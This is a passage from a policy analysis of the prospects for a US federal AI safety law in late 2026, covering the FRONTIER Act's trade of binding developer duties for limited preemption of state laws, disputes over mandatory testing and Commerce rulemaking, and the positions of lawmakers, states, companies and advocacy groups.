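The most likely route to a larger law is a trade in which Congress puts binding safety duties on frontier developers and limits what states can do on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act already combines the two. Trump would get part of the national standard he has asked for, and Democrats would get duties that a later president could not revoke without Congress.

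Trump's interview weakened his bargaining position in such a trade, if anyone takes it at face value. A president who dreads guardrails can demand a lot for accepting them, but if Trump doesn't mind them, Democrats can ask why they should give up state laws to get his signature. This may be one reason he talked about vetoes twelve days later.

Testing is one of the two main points on which Senate Democrats and Thune disagree, according to Kight. Thune's bill with Klobuchar would require companies to report serious risks in frontier models and plan how to deal with them, but would make testing before release voluntary. Democrats want that testing to be mandatory. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to become Senate majority leader, has also promised mandatory independent evaluation and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The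 FRONTIER Act offers a possible compromise because it would require annual audits but would not make companies wait for one before each release.

Mandatory testing also requires staff, and the government's AI testing center has a budget of $15 million. The June draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have authorised $100 million a year, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), and would have let the center pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate bill. If Congress required tests without funding them, releases would be delayed, and Trump's complaint about falling behind would become much more convincing.

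The second disagreement is over whether the Commerce Department should have rulemaking authority, the power to issue binding regulations under the law. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, supports this. Thune worries that it would give the executive branch too much power. But AI changes quickly, and without that authority Congress would have to amend the statute each time the details went out of date.

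Democrats have their own reason to hesitate over the FRONTIER Act, which would give new powers to a department they plan to investigate. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that on 23 November Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, promised an investigation into "corrupt abuse of power by Howard Lutnick and the Department of Commerce". The bill would let Lutnick suspend models and, according to Capitol Releases, would create an under secretary at his department to receive incident reports. Trahan has argued that Commerce is still the right place for these powers because the public can see what it does, whereas a national security agency would work out of sight. The bill's requirements for written findings and court review would help with both Thune's worry and the Democrats'.

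Cantwell opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak, which implies that she might accept preemption if the standard were strong. Hickenlooper's letter does not mention state laws, although his state was the first the Justice Department targeted. Jeffries cited Trahan's work in September as an example of what his party was doing on AI. But Democrats had split over her draft in June, and Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one group as looking for compromise and another as wanting sweeping rules. The group that wants sweeping rules now has less reason to compromise.

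Cruz, who led the push for the 2025 moratorium, said in September that his committee was working on a possible vote on an AI bill, but asked, "do we get bipartisan agreement?" From January he will no longer chair the committee, and Cantwell is in line to replace him. Her demands will then be in the text from the beginning, and Cruz will be asking for changes. This shift results from the election and would have happened even without Trump's televised remarks about AI.

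State officials, including the 26 attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September, have asked for federal action without offering to give up their own laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) reported on 29 November that EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025. EPIC's argument that no president or agency can erase a state law does not apply to Congress. The FRONTIER Act's enforcement role for attorneys general might satisfy states with no frontier safety law, but California, New York and Illinois would be giving up frontier safety laws they already have.

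AI companies are asking for less than they could, given their size. Altman called it a "great idea" to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and said OpenAI would do it. Before publishing his September essay, Amodei discussed Thune's bill with him by phone. Six companies promised outside audits in the September accord, so a law requiring audits would mainly add penalties.

The July bill offers companies less in return than the June draft did. The June draft would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, but industry groups still opposed it. The July bill preempts only rules about catastrophic risk, so the training-data law would probably survive. The bill would do little for a company that mainly wants relief from dozens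 of state laws on chatbots, hiring and copyright.

Safety and consumer groups disagree about how much preemption of state law to accept in exchange for federal rules. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, supports the FRONTIER Act. ARI objects that the bill's preemption has no end date and that developers would decide whether the benefits of a dangerous model justified releasing it. ARI acknowledges that the government could halt the release, but only after the developer had made that decision. The Institute for Law & AI thought Congress should reject the June draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an "excellent first step". The sponsors have since narrowed the preemption.

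An obvious compromise would combine the narrow preemption of the July bill with the three-year limit of the June draft. The limit would help the states more than it seems to, because companies that liked having a single standard would need Congress to renew the preemption before it expired, and members could ask for stronger duties in exchange. For the same reason, Trump and the companies would want the preemption to be permanent.

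Even then, Trump would get much less than he asked for in 2025. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the midterms could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. The FRONTIER Act would have that result, because its preemption covers only catastrophic risk.

Judging by the positions people have stated, China is less of an obstacle than whether Trump would accept limits on his own discretion and whether Democrats would rather wait. Trump's condition would allow most of these duties. From January, Democrats can block any preemption bill they dislike, and states can keep legislating in the meantime. But if Democrats wait, another incident like July's could happen while no federal duties are in force. Hickenlooper also called the next two years an "audition" for his party before the presidential election, and to pass a law by then, Democrats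 need the support of Trump or many Republicans.

### From the interview to early December

No talks between the White House and Democratic leaders about a specific AI bill had become public by early December. That is not surprising after four weeks, with the new Congress not yet in office, but Trump could have named a bill he liked or sent someone to meet Cantwell before January.

Trump's choice of Stephen Miller as chief of staff, announced on the night of the interview, probably made cooperation with congressional Democrats harder in general. The chief of staff often runs the president's dealings with Congress, and many Democrats detest Miller for designing Trump's immigration policy. The appointment is weak evidence of what Trump will do about AI, because others have led his policy on it.

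On 18 November the House Homeland Security Committee questioned the administration about the recent technology outages. The witnesses included Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security. The Kill Switch Act would give both men the power to act against a harmful AI system.

The outages affected the debate, although they are no argument for an AI law if officials were right that there had been no cyberattack. Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, warned in The Washington Post that mostly harmless outages could one day give way to something much worse. Five days after the hearing, Van Hollen mentioned the recent disruptions when he published his AI plan and called for "enforceable guardrails today" with a longer-term framework to follow. He used the same word as Trump, "guardrails," but explained what he meant by it.

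His plan responded to Hickenlooper, who had asked both candidates for majority leader to have AI rules ready on their first day. Hickenlooper suggested a Senate select committee on AI, while Van Hollen preferred a joint committee with the House and wanted the existing committees to keep pressing the industry. A new committee could bring in expertise that Congress lacks, but it could also delay legislation, since it would need members, staff and an agreement with the committees that already have jurisdiction over AI. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported on 20 November that Senate Democrats were still debating how to set guardrails quickly.

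Hickok and Rotenberg were more worried about secrecy. As majority leader in 2023, Schumer held much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors, which they called a consequential mistake. They want the next leader to hold public hearings. A deal with Trump would be difficult to negotiate in public, because neither side likes to reveal what it is willing to give up. But the text would also need support from people outside the negotiations, including safety groups and state officials who have defeated preemption before.

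Democrats were also planning investigations, and Nvidia was near the top of their list. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in early December that smugglers had gotten the company's chips into China. Democrats can investigate without Trump's signature, so for many of them this will be an easier way to show results than passing a bill. More voters have direct experience with data centers than with rogue AI agents, and Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, was preparing one large bill on the centers' electricity costs, water use and secrecy.

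The outgoing Congress still had to finish the annual defense bill. Republican leaders had tried to use the previous year's bill to preempt state AI laws, but this time the AI dispute that drew attention was over chips. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that lawmakers were waiting for Trump's approval to add stricter chip export controls to the bill. Such controls would fit his wish to stay ahead of China.

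Republicans could in theory have tried once more to pass preemption before losing their majorities. With the 53 Senate seats they won in 2024, they would have needed seven Democrats to end a filibuster, and those Democrats could expect better terms by waiting until January. A bill passed in the last days of December would also have needed Trump's signature, because once Congress adjourns for good, an unsigned bill dies instead of becoming law.
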